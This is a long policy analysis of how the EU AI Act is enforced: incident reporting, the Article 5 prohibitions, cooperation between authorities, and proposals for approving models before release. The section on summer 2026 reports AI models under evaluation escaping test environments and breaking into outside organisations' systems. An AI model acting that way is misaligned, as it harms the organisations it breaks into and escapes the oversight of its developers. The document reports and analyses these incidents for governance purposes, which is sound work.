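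Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. Zoumpalova suggests advertising this right as widely as travellers' right to compensation for delays. But passengers know when their flight is late, while rejected job applicants may not know that software ranked them, and can't compare their score with anyone else's. Travellers can also get money by complaining, whereas a complaint under Article 85 can prompt an investigation but brings no compensation. Complaints will probably reveal visible faults, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, much more often than hidden discrimination.

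### What incident databases can and cannot show

Incident databases collect reports so that officials can look for patterns, much like the evidence libraries in Zandermann's framework. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news coverage and groups articles about the same event into one entry. The OECD has a monitor that tracks news reports. In 2025 it also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including what happened, how severe the harm was, whom it affected and what the system was for. The Commission's draft guidance is meant to align EU reporting with both OECD projects.

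Common criteria let authorities combine their records. If several countries recorded a system's purpose and the affected group in the same way, an official could quickly find every recorded case in which recruitment software disadvantaged returning parents. A single well-documented entry can also prove that a kind of failure is possible, so inspectors can look for it in other products. But the 29 criteria are less useful when answers are missing or poor. A journalist reporting an incident may not know which model a company used, and it is hard to prevent similar failures when the record doesn't explain the first one.

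Incident counts are much less informative, because databases rarely record how often people use a system. Suppose one system has 40 reported incidents in two million uses and another has 10 in 100,000. The second has a quarter as many incidents but five times the rate. Trends are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If reports double in a year, systems may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention.

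An authority with several reporting channels can roughly estimate how many incidents it misses. Suppose providers report 60 incidents in a year, the public reports 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The public reported 12 of the providers' 60, or 20%. If it reports 20% of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of about 200. The authority knows of 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so it has missed more than half. This estimate assumes that incidents reported by providers are no more likely than others to be reported by the public. Spectacular failures tend to reach both lists, which makes the estimate too low, and no database can count harm that nobody has noticed.

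### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to outside organisations during testing. According to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

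Article 73 would not have required any of these companies to tell an authority, because it applies to high-risk systems on the market and the incidents involved general-purpose models under test. Article 55 sets a separate duty, which has applied since August 2025 to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that these providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

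Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers models that are still being tested. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", in the wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it exempts research, testing and development before release. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but a company whose model escapes from a closed test did not intend to test it in the real world. Some break-ins may also fall outside the definition of a serious incident. One that the victim repairs within a day may not cause serious harm to property, even if it reveals a dangerous ability.

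Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act's scope is one reason to expect such differences. The provider's duties arguably cover an escaped model that is a version of one already on sale in the EU, but the exemption for testing is a stronger defence if the company has never released the model.

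Herbosch notes that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials reacted to the incidents on 31 July by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

It has since used them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes requests for information that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)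 calls this the first test of how the EU enforces its AI rules.

These events support Zoumpalova's case for mandatory reports. The companies disclosed the incidents, but the AI Office did not have all the information it wanted, and a less open company could argue that it had no duty to report. The EU could close this gap by requiring a report whenever a model gets out of a test environment, even if the model is not on sale and has caused no serious harm.

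Few of these reports would go directly to the national authorities the UNESCO volume was written for. If a model enters a company's systems, the company may have to notify a cybersecurity agency under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law. That agency could therefore learn of the incident before the country's AI authority does.

### The prohibitions in force

Zoumpalova distinguishes red lines on uses, which limit what people may do with AI, from red lines on behaviours, which limit what an AI system may do. A ban on using AI to manipulate children belongs to the first group, and a ban on systems that copy themselves without human control belongs to the second. Article 5 of the AI Act now has ten entries (nine if the two added in 2026 count as one, as in the Commission's overview). In simplified form, they prohibit:

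- manipulative or subliminal techniques that cause significant harm;
- harmful exploitation of people's age, disability, or social or economic situation;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest only on profiling or personality traits;
- untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases;
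- emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions;
- the generation of realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent;
- the generation of child sexual abuse material.

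The last two prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the Omnibus through the European Parliament, said that "nudification" apps overwhelmingly affect women. A provider breaks the new rules if it intends its system to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A person or organisation using the system breaks them only by using it to produce such material.

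Nearly all of these are limits on uses. No entry prohibits a model from breaking into computers, although Zoumpalova called this unacceptable eight months before the July incident. Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had already called for red lines on cyberattacks, self-replication, power-seeking, deception and help with weapons. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers similar risks and adds the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Zoumpalova also cites a campaign, supported by more than 300 prominent people, that asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. No such agreement appears to exist as the deadline approaches.

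### Two training cases: BigBank and RemoteExam

Zoumpalova uses two fictional companies from UNESCO's training material to show how an authority might enforce Article 5. BigBank wants to scan the public space in front of a branch, starting 50 metres before customers reach the door. An authority would have to establish several facts:

1. **Whether the system identifies people.** Software that counts visitors does not. Software that compares faces with a database does.
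2. **Who is using it, and for what purpose.** The ban on real-time identification covers law enforcement, which the Act defines as work by the responsible authorities or on their behalf. A bank that looks out for known fraudsters on its own account is probably outside it.
3. **Where the faces in the database came from.** If BigBank or its supplier collected them indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, the ban on scraping could apply.

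Officials could find the answers in the system's documentation, the contract with the supplier and a sample of the database. If neither ban applies, the system is still likely to be high-risk, which would bring duties from December 2027. Until then, data protection law gives officials a better basis for action. It strictly limits the use of biometric data to identify people, and passers-by have not agreed to be scanned.

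BigBank, which Zoumpalova treats as the clearer of the two cases, is less clear than it looks because the same cameras and software could be unlawful when the police use them but fall outside Article 5 when a bank does.

RemoteExam monitors students during online exams and flags suspicious behaviour, such as looking down or out of the frame. The ban on emotion recognition applies in education, so the authority must find out whether the system infers emotions from students' faces, voices or movements. Recording that a student looked down does not count as inferring an emotion, but concluding from their face that they are anxious probably does. Zoumpalova also mentions deception, which is harder to classify because an intention to cheat is not obviously an emotion.

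The company may say that its software tracks only eye and head movements. The authority could check this by having actors record 100 exam sessions twice, making the same movements each time, first with a calm face and then with an anxious one. Suppose the system flags 10 of the calm recordings and 28 of the anxious ones. If the two sets are treated as separate samples, the gap of 18 percentage points is about 3.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

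That would show facial expressions affect the result, but not that the system classifies emotions. Officials would also need to see what the developers trained the system to recognise and what output examiners receive. If it does not infer emotions, it remains lawful as a high-risk system, because Annex III lists software that detects prohibited behaviour in exams.

### The chapter's legal references

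An official who followed the chapter's references to the Act would cite the wrong provisions in an enforcement decision.

| Subject | Article cited in the chapter | What that article covers | Correct article |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority's power to order correction, withdrawal or recall | 20 | The duty of providers to correct their own high-risk systems | 79 |
| Penalties | 83 | Formal faults, such as a missing CE marking | 99 |

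The mistake about Article 20 matters because a company could challenge an order that rested on the wrong legal basis. Article 20 binds providers, applies only to high-risk systems and does not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest, whereas the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The chapter's substance is more accurate than its references. Authorities do have these powers, and Zoumpalova correctly gives the maximum fine for a prohibited practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The definition of a serious incident is also correct apart from a misprint.

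### Fixed prohibitions and changing systems

The report calls for fixed prohibitions and also rejects one-time checks. These positions are compatible because a rule can stay the same while authorities keep checking whether a system breaks it. For example, RemoteExam might track only eye movements when it goes on sale and start inferring anxiety after an update. An authority that had cleared the first version would have to check the updated version under the same ban.

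The new rule on intimate images goes further, because what counts as an adequate safeguard depends on the state of the art and on known misuse. An image generator could be lawful when released and become unlawful months later if users found a way around its filters and the provider did nothing. An authority would most obviously learn of this through complaints and incident reports.

Fixed lists of prohibited uses can go out of date, and companies can design products that fall just outside them. Legislators added the ban on nudification apps only after the apps had spread widely. Judging each system by its effects instead would catch more new dangers, but authorities would need evidence of harm before acting, and companies would find the outcome harder to predict. Zoumpalova seeks some of the benefits of both approaches by asking authorities to interpret the existing bans as technology changes.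 But the more freely they do so, the less certainty developers have, which weakens the chapter's argument that red lines help business. Published guidance that all member states follow would reduce this problem.

Red lines on behaviour are harder to reconcile with Zandermann's criticism of certification. Zoumpalova gives the example of a rule requiring developers to prove that their systems will not copy themselves without human control. Proof required before release would itself be a one-time check. As with the doctors' test of Prevvine's chatbot, a clean result would not rule out rare failures. A model that passed 1,000 independent tests could still break the rule in about 0.3% of similar uses. To enforce such a rule, authorities would need reports of violations after release, and of escapes during testing, which the Act may not currently require.

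## Cooperation between authorities

An AI hiring tool can break several laws at once, and different authorities often enforce them. Suppose a retail chain ranks job applicants with software that puts women returning from parental leave at a disadvantage, as the start-up's prototype in the sandbox did. Four authorities might have an interest in the case.

| Law | Authority | What it would examine |
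|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Market surveillance authority | Whether the provider tested the software for bias and documented its risks |
| Data protection law | Data protection authority | Whether the chain may use applicants' data in this way, and whether a person makes the final decision |
| Equality law | Equality body | Whether the ranking disadvantages women without a good reason |
| Labour law | Labour inspectorate | Whether the chain informed staff representatives about the software |

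A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will probably go to the equality body, which knows the law but has never seen the provider's test results. The market surveillance authority can demand those results, but it may not know about the complaint. The authorities could also give the chain conflicting advice. For example, the equality body may want it to compare scores by ethnic origin, even though data protection law limits this.

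*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how member states are organising supervision, explains that equality bodies and other national bodies protecting fundamental rights can request the documentation that the AI Act requires for Annex III systems. They can also ask the market surveillance authority to test a system. These powers will be of little use for hiring tools until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

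### Antunes's argument about administrative habit

Carlos Moreira Antunes of Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre argues in *Pathways on Capacity Building* that this kind of fragmentation comes mainly from how administrations work, and much less from the technology. When something new appears, administrations divide it into narrow specialisms and do not put the pieces back together. Each authority stores its knowledge as if in a warehouse and shares it only when it must. Antunes would prefer supervision to work like a watershed, with knowledge flowing continuously between authorities as water does between connected streams.

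Antunes thinks the way officials interpret two legal principles makes the problem worse. The principle of legality allows an authority to act only within the law, and officials who read it rigidly wait for new legislation before they try anything. Subsidiarity is meant to keep decisions close to the people they affect, but according to the chapter, national authorities in practice either wait for a signal from EU institutions or interpret European rules from a national perspective. Antunes wants to keep both principles, but complains that the debate has moved from "what needs to be done" to "who should do it".

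The evidence for this diagnosis is mixed. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* gives three reasons why so many member states were late in naming their authorities. One is that France reportedly had difficulty dividing powers between authorities, which fits Antunes's account well. The other two, that Luxembourg's parliament was still examining its bill and that Germany had held an early election, have little to do with administrative culture.

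How authorities divide their work also matters to people with a complaint. When Denmark's rules on chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August 2026, the country had not yet decided who would supervise them because a bill on the subject had lapsed at the March election. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council, objected that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

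### Supervision over a system's whole life

Antunes proposes that authorities organise their work around the AI system, from its first tests to its updates and failures. A coordinating body would regularly bring together everyone involved in supervising the system, propose joint teams and pass on information nationally and internationally. It would connect the authorities but not rank above them. Antunes compares this approach to doctors visiting a patient instead of sending the patient from one department to the next.

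The main tool would be a "regulatory card", which records a system's tests, release, updates, incidents, uses and inspections, as well as the authorities' dialogue with the company. The chapter only lists these headings, but a card for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Month | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tests find no disadvantage for returning parents | Provider |
| April | An update changes how the software scores work experience | Provider |
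| July | Two rejected applicants complain after parental leave | Equality body |
| August | Recruiters turn out to reject everyone below a fixed score | Labour inspectorate |

Together, these entries give officials good reason to repeat the January tests on the updated version and look closely at applicants just below the cut-off, though none of them proves a breach. The card would help with the problem of outdated conformity assessments because it would connect a complaint to a particular change in the product.

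The chapter does not say who could read the card, or whether an inspector could use information that a company had given another authority in confidence. Companies would want to know both. One card might also not be enough for a product that every employer sets up differently. Antunes also wants "mandatory intermediate approval requirements" in the joint work. These could slow down an urgent case if several authorities had to agree first.

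Antunes draws lessons from cybersecurity, which is only a partial model for AI. A company under attack usually wants help and gains from sharing what it knows, whereas an AI provider accused of discrimination has reason to keep quiet. Antunes notes that cybersecurity rules deal mostly with technical dangers and AI rules mostly with people's rights, but the proposal takes little account of the companies' different motives.

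Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre shows that an agency can build such a network. It has seven regional competence centres, an observatory that brings together research from several disciplines, and communities in which organisations share information. A high council connects policymakers with sector regulators, police, courts and defence. The chapter does not report whether any of this has made incidents rarer or responses faster.

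### One lead authority or many

Antunes cites the Netherlands and Cyprus as countries whose published models include the kind of coordinator the chapter recommends. The two countries organise supervision in almost opposite ways, so the proposal seems compatible with either approach. The Future of Life Institute describes both systems in a June 2026 overview, along with Ireland's system and Germany's, which was then a draft.

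| Country | Who polices AI systems | Who coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications | The same office |
| Germany | Mainly the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | The same agency |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | The enterprise minister, until a planned National AI Office takes over |
| Netherlands (draft law) | Ten sectoral authorities | The data protection authority and RDI |

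The Act required member states to name market surveillance authorities, as well as notifying authorities to approve and monitor notified bodies, by 2 August 2025. At least ten of the 27 states had named both by late 2026. In June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had named both, 12 that had partly met the requirement and six that had named neither. Germany can be added because its law took effect on 29 July, as Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports. There may be more by now, since Poland's lower house passed its bill in June, but there appears to be no newer full count.

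The count is weak evidence of whether supervision works. The institute includes Denmark among its nine because a 2025 Danish law named three market surveillance authorities, but the Danish ministry said in August 2026 that it was still working on naming supervisors for the transparency rules. A state can evidently have authorities for some parts of the Act and not for others.

Estimates of the number of authorities vary even more. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries. The law firm CMS counts about fifty times as many in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, partly because it includes the authorities that already police products such as machinery or toys and will become responsible for any AI in them.

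Cabas Arráiz classes 67% of the 30 countries as federated, meaning that several existing regulators share enforcement, and 26.7% as centralised. Some of these arrangements are still only planned. The centralised group includes Austria, Belgium and Estonia, which had not yet appointed any authority in June, and the Netherlands, whose draft law divides the work among ten authorities.

The best argument for specialised regulators is that where AI can do harm, it is usually part of something else, such as a scanner, a loan decision or a crane. A medicines agency already knows which diagnostic errors are dangerous, has inspectors who visit manufacturers, and can compare an AI product with the older device it replaces. A general AI authority would have to build the same expertise or ask the medicines agency for help. CMS concludes that no single authority can supervise AI in every case, because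 the technology is so closely tied to the products and services that contain it.

Specialised supervision also suits companies that already deal with a regulator. A bank, for example, can discuss its credit model with officials who know its business instead of having to explain lending to a telecoms agency.

The argument for a central agency is that few people know how to test AI, and 15 authorities would compete to hire them. Authorities may also interpret the same requirement differently, so that a provider whose product serves both banks and employers gets two answers. *KI-MIG*, by the German testing association TÜV-Verband, welcomes Germany's choice of a central agency and calls for capable market surveillance to follow quickly. The association's members test and certify products, so they have an interest in dealing with one authority. Applicants rejected by a hiring tool would benefit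 too, because the chosen agency, the Federal Network Agency, is also Germany's central complaints body for breaches of the Act.

A central office also makes coordination simpler. Fifteen authorities that deal with each other directly have 105 relationships to maintain (15 × 14 ÷ 2), but only 15 if they work through a coordinating office. Ireland can have such an office and keep its specialised regulators. A single AI authority would still have to cooperate with other bodies over the retail chain, because the equality body, the data protection authority and the labour inspectorate would continue to enforce their own laws. A central team that tests systems for all the specialised regulators, together with a single contact point for complaints, would probably provide most of the benefits of both models.

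### Cooperation within the EU

The problem grows when the provider is in another country. If an Irish firm sells the hiring tool to the retail chain in Poland, the harm occurs in Poland, but the engineers who understand the tool work in Ireland. Thibault Schrepel, who has mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021, found that more than half apply the AI Act. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) argues that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences between national rules do.

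EU law already obliges market surveillance authorities to help each other. Under the general regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems, an authority that cannot get the information it needs to finish an investigation can send a reasoned request to its counterpart in another member state, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that authorities must also inform the Commission and the other member states of any measures they adopt and the results of their risk evaluations, and that they can propose joint investigations with the Commission.

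Officials can use these powers only if they know whom to ask, so each member state must name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* describes this office as the one that the European Commission and the other countries' contact points deal with. In spring 2026 the Commission listed a contact for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those entries were provisional.

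*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) compares the Act with data protection law, which goes further in requiring cooperation. Data protection authorities must work together on cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", led by the authority of the country where the company has its main base. A European board of these authorities issues guidance and can settle disputes between them with binding decisions. The AI Act has no such lead authority for high-risk systems that national authorities supervise, and its AI Board, with one representative from each state, can only advise and coordinate. Marcelin reports that researchers worry this will lead to uneven enforcement.

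A drawback of the one-stop shop is that everyone depends on the authority in the company's home country, and a slow one delays justice for people across the Union. The EU has since adopted more procedural rules for cross-border data protection cases, which suggests that the duty to cooperate did not work smoothly by itself. The AI Act lets the Polish authority act against the hiring tool without waiting for Ireland, but French and Spanish officials may first spend months investigating the same product.

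The AI Board reduces this risk somewhat. It has a permanent sub-group in which market surveillance and notifying authorities exchange experience, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also support national authorities on request, which should benefit small countries most.

### Rotenberg's proposals

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy organisation, extends the argument worldwide in *Pathways on Capacity Building*. Countries have set up their authorities in very different ways, but the authorities' tasks are much the same, and companies sell the same systems in many countries. Rotenberg argues that authorities can therefore learn from each other without harmonising their laws. If a credit-scoring system disadvantages a group in one country, an authority elsewhere can check similar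 systems before anyone there complains.

Regulators in other fields have cooperated for years. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, adopts non-binding resolutions that, according to the chapter, often influence national law. Consumer protection agencies carry out joint "sweeps", searching websites for unfair practices at the same time. In banking, the authorities of a bank's home country and of the other countries where it operates form a supervisory college to exchange information about the bank, assess it together and coordinate their actions.

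Rotenberg recommends several measures for AI:

- **Shared information.** Authorities would exchange incident reports, test methods, decisions and observations about the market through a secure online service that UNESCO could host or coordinate.
- **A map of responsibilities.** It would show who supervises AI in each country and sector.
- **Annual surveys.** Authorities would report on their investigations, guidance, staff and difficulties, so that each could compare itself with others.
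- **Good practices.** Working groups would write non-binding advice on subjects such as documentation, human oversight and complaints.
- **Regular contact.** Annual meetings, outside experts, a public website and a programme lasting several years would keep the work going.

Authorities cannot share a company's trade secrets, or information from an open investigation, with every member. They would therefore sort material into public, shared and confidential, and use anonymous summaries where these are enough. Rotenberg also asks for translations, since an authority with few staff may not be able to use a test manual in a foreign language.

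These measures are sensible, and most are cheap, but they are weaker than the precedents. According to the chapter, authorities could adapt the templates, meetings and protocols of supervisory colleges, but its list of mechanisms includes no joint assessment of a company and no duty to answer another authority's request. A college for the hiring tool could bring together the Irish authority and those of every country where employers use the software. These authorities could agree on one set of tests instead of each asking the provider for a different one.

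Rotenberg gives little evidence that cooperation improves supervision. The chapter calls independent authorities "strong predictors" of a country's ability to manage the risks of AI, but gives no figures. A country with a well-funded data protection authority probably also has good courts and a capable civil service, which may explain its better results. The networks in other fields show that authorities with very different resources are willing to cooperate, but the chapter does not compare regulators before and after they joined a network.

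### UNESCO's global network

Rotenberg sees the Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities (GNAIS), which UNESCO convenes, as the focal point for this work. UNESCO launched the network at a forum in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025, as Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* reports. A January 2026 update to Werner's *UNESCO announces new AI project* (2023) incorrectly states that UNESCO announced the network's creation in December 2025. An official from Luxembourg's data protection authority attended a closed session at the forum where existing members discussed their priorities, according to CNPD (2025).

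GNAIS is open to institutions responsible for AI regulation, data protection, digital governance, cybersecurity or the oversight of innovation, not only to market surveillance authorities, according to a UNESCO text reproduced in *Strengthening AI Governance in Africa* (2026) by SUFE, a Shanghai university. UNESCO leads the network, but there appears to be no public list of members or account of how they make decisions. One known member is the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which joined in Paris in 2025 (Alriyadh Daily, *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*).

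The network's main visible activity in 2026 was recruitment. On 31 March, UNESCO presented the network to ministries, regulators and researchers in Libreville, Gabon. Stéphane Nze-Nguema, a UNESCO official, said there that Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join, and the first in its subregion. So nine months after its launch, GNAIS still had no members in a large part of Africa, although it is supposed to help authorities with few resources. Gabon does not appear to have announced joining since then.

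GNAIS has no binding power, so it cannot order a company to do anything, make a member hand over documents or settle a dispute between two authorities. It does not appear to have published a survey, a map of responsibilities or any guidance by early December 2026, so most of Rotenberg's programme remains to be carried out.

GNAIS's broad membership could make confidential exchanges difficult. The AI Act requires European authorities to be independent and impartial, while public descriptions of GNAIS mention no such condition. An EU authority may hesitate to share details of an investigation with an agency that also carries out its government's AI strategy. General lessons and test methods are much easier to share.

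Two smaller groups have an advantage here because their members have more in common. The Working Group for Competent Authorities on AI is a voluntary European forum. Its members set up small teams on particular subjects that report back to the whole group, and Antunes's centre chairs the cybersecurity team. NOBAREG is a Nordic-Baltic working group on regulatory issues. The programme of the Paris roundtable, UNESCO's *Capacity Building for Competent Authorities on AI* (2025), lists NOBAREG's representative, Thomas Nortvedt, as a speaker on how authorities can organise their work.

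| Group | Who takes part | Basis | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board and its sub-groups | EU member states | The AI Act | Advice, coordination and exchange between authorities |
| Working Group for Competent Authorities on AI | European authorities that wish to join | Voluntary | Shared methods and tools, specialist teams |
| NOBAREG | Nordic and Baltic countries | Regional cooperation | Exchange on regulatory questions |
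| GNAIS | Authorities from around the world | UNESCO initiative | Peer learning, contacts and training resources |

The European group can be more practical than GNAIS because most of its members apply the same law. If one of them develops a test for bias against returning parents, the others can use it to enforce the same articles. An authority in Gabon could borrow the test, but would first have to find out which of its own laws such bias might breach. GNAIS can offer contacts that no European group has, which are useful, for instance, when a hiring tool from outside the EU has already caused complaints elsewhere.

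Rotenberg's map of responsibilities would be a good first project for GNAIS because it involves no trade secrets and members could supply the information themselves. It would also need constant updating. Ireland's point of contact was due to change within a year of its appointment, and the Netherlands was still debating its law when Cabas Arráiz published a database that put the country in the wrong group.

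## The case for approval before release

Shared incident reports help authorities learn from harm that has already happened. Supporters of approval before release want to prevent the first incident too. They would require developers to show that a system is safe enough before anyone uses it, and let an authority or a licensed tester refuse approval. Zandermann is right that such a check cannot guarantee safety later, but it can still prevent harm that would otherwise be found through monitoring only after it happened.

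### What an early check can prevent

Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a dangerously low priority to one call in 1,000. If control rooms used it for 10,000 calls a day, it would make about ten such errors a day. A test on 3,000 representative calls before release would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If the testers recognised the error, the developer could correct the fault before any caller waited too long for an ambulance.

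Monitoring would probably find the same fault, but ten callers a day would suffer in the meantime. If the control rooms took a week to notice the fault, and the provider and the authority then took the full 15 and 7 days the AI Act allows them, 290 callers would suffer.

An authority may be unable to stop harm from the most capable models once it has begun. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards against misuse are unreliable, and that a model can spread widely if its developer publishes it or someone steals it. An order to withdraw the model would then achieve little, because copies would be running on other people's computers. The paper discusses licences for releasing such models, and possibly for developing them, as one way to enforce safety standards.

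Approval also shifts the burden of proof from the authority to the company that wants to use the model. In the lending example, 100 applicants per group were too few to show that the gap had grown, so an authority that relied on monitoring would have had to wait. If the lender had needed approval, it would have had to collect more data before using the model. In *Safe before Sale*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Stein and Dunlop (2023) recommend this shift for large general-purpose models. Their example is the FDA, which requires manufacturers to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective. They want approval in addition to monitoring, with reviews continuing throughout a model's life.

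Approval before release would give companies a clear standard. A firm that passes a published test knows it may sell its product, whereas Zandermann would let authorities add new indicators after release. In the EU this advantage is mostly theoretical for now, because most of the AI Act's harmonised standards are unfinished. Publishing the test also gives developers an incentive to train their systems specifically to pass it.

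### Amodei's proposals

The most prominent current proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the most capable AI models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly made. He wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

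Amodei's second plan, published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), would start the checks earlier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes most of the plan's details, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
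| Checks | Outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power | Outside testing, plus a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally |
| What the government could block | Release, including models already released | Release, internal use and training |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other major risks to national security |
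| Who would check | A government agency, or private organisations that it authorises | The same, plus evaluators inside the company with roughly an employee's access |
| Speed of development | Automated research is one of the risks to test for | A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and a block on models whose safety lags behind their abilities |

The November version closes a gap that the incidents of summer 2026 exposed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure were still under evaluation, so a rule requiring approval only before release would not have stopped them.

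Amodei argues that voluntary restraint is not enough because one company that defects can put the public at risk. Anthropic's own conduct illustrates the competitive pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he rejects a general pause.

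Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules, and Axios expected critics to accuse it of trying to lock in its own dominance. Rules for frontier companies would burden Anthropic and its closest rivals first, which weakens the charge, but a competitor that was catching up would face the burden of approval just as it became a threat. Criticism also comes from people who want stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate", but supports Amodei's demand that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. Without that rule, a company could use its approval as an excuse for such harm.

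Most readers of the UNESCO volume would still face their present problems under these proposals. Amodei would let officials block models only over a few catastrophic risks, partly to keep them from using the power arbitrarily or for political favours. Neither plan would require approval for a hiring tool that discriminates against returning parents.

Amodei also concedes that approval can be required too early. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers of AI would appear or how to test for them, so a law might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. He complains that medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and warns that AI could overload the agencies with new drugs. An AI approval agency could face the same problem if developers used AI to produce new models faster than it could test them.

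American lawmakers have mostly proposed something short of approval. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would require audits of four leading developers every six months. The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, would combine independent audits with incident reporting and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another framework would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

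### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

Zandermann contrasts AI with aviation, nuclear power and electricity, but not with medicines, and describes preventing a plane crash or reactor failure as "a finite technical objective". Zandermann's paper in the UNESCO volume also treats medicine and aviation as models for AI in some respects. It cites a European Medicines Agency pilot as an example of flexible regulation, and international databases of air accidents and drug side effects as precedents for evidence libraries.

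Regulators in all three fields combine approval with supervision that lasts as long as the product is in use.

| Field | Before use | During use | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Approval of the design, and a certificate for each aircraft | Manufacturers report failures; regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet | Major design changes need new approval |
| Nuclear power | A licence, which in the United States lasts up to 40 years and is renewable | Inspectors based at the plant; in the EU, a full safety review at least every ten years | American operators may make minor changes that meet set criteria; others need a licence amendment |
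| Medicines | Clinical trials and marketing approval | Reports of side effects, further studies, new warnings, withdrawal | New uses need approval |

Medicines show why regulators need both approval before release and monitoring afterwards. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking thalidomide's manufacturer for better evidence, so the agency never approved the drug as a sedative. In countries that had allowed it, thousands of babies were born with severe malformations before doctors traced the cause, so monitoring identified the danger too late to protect them.

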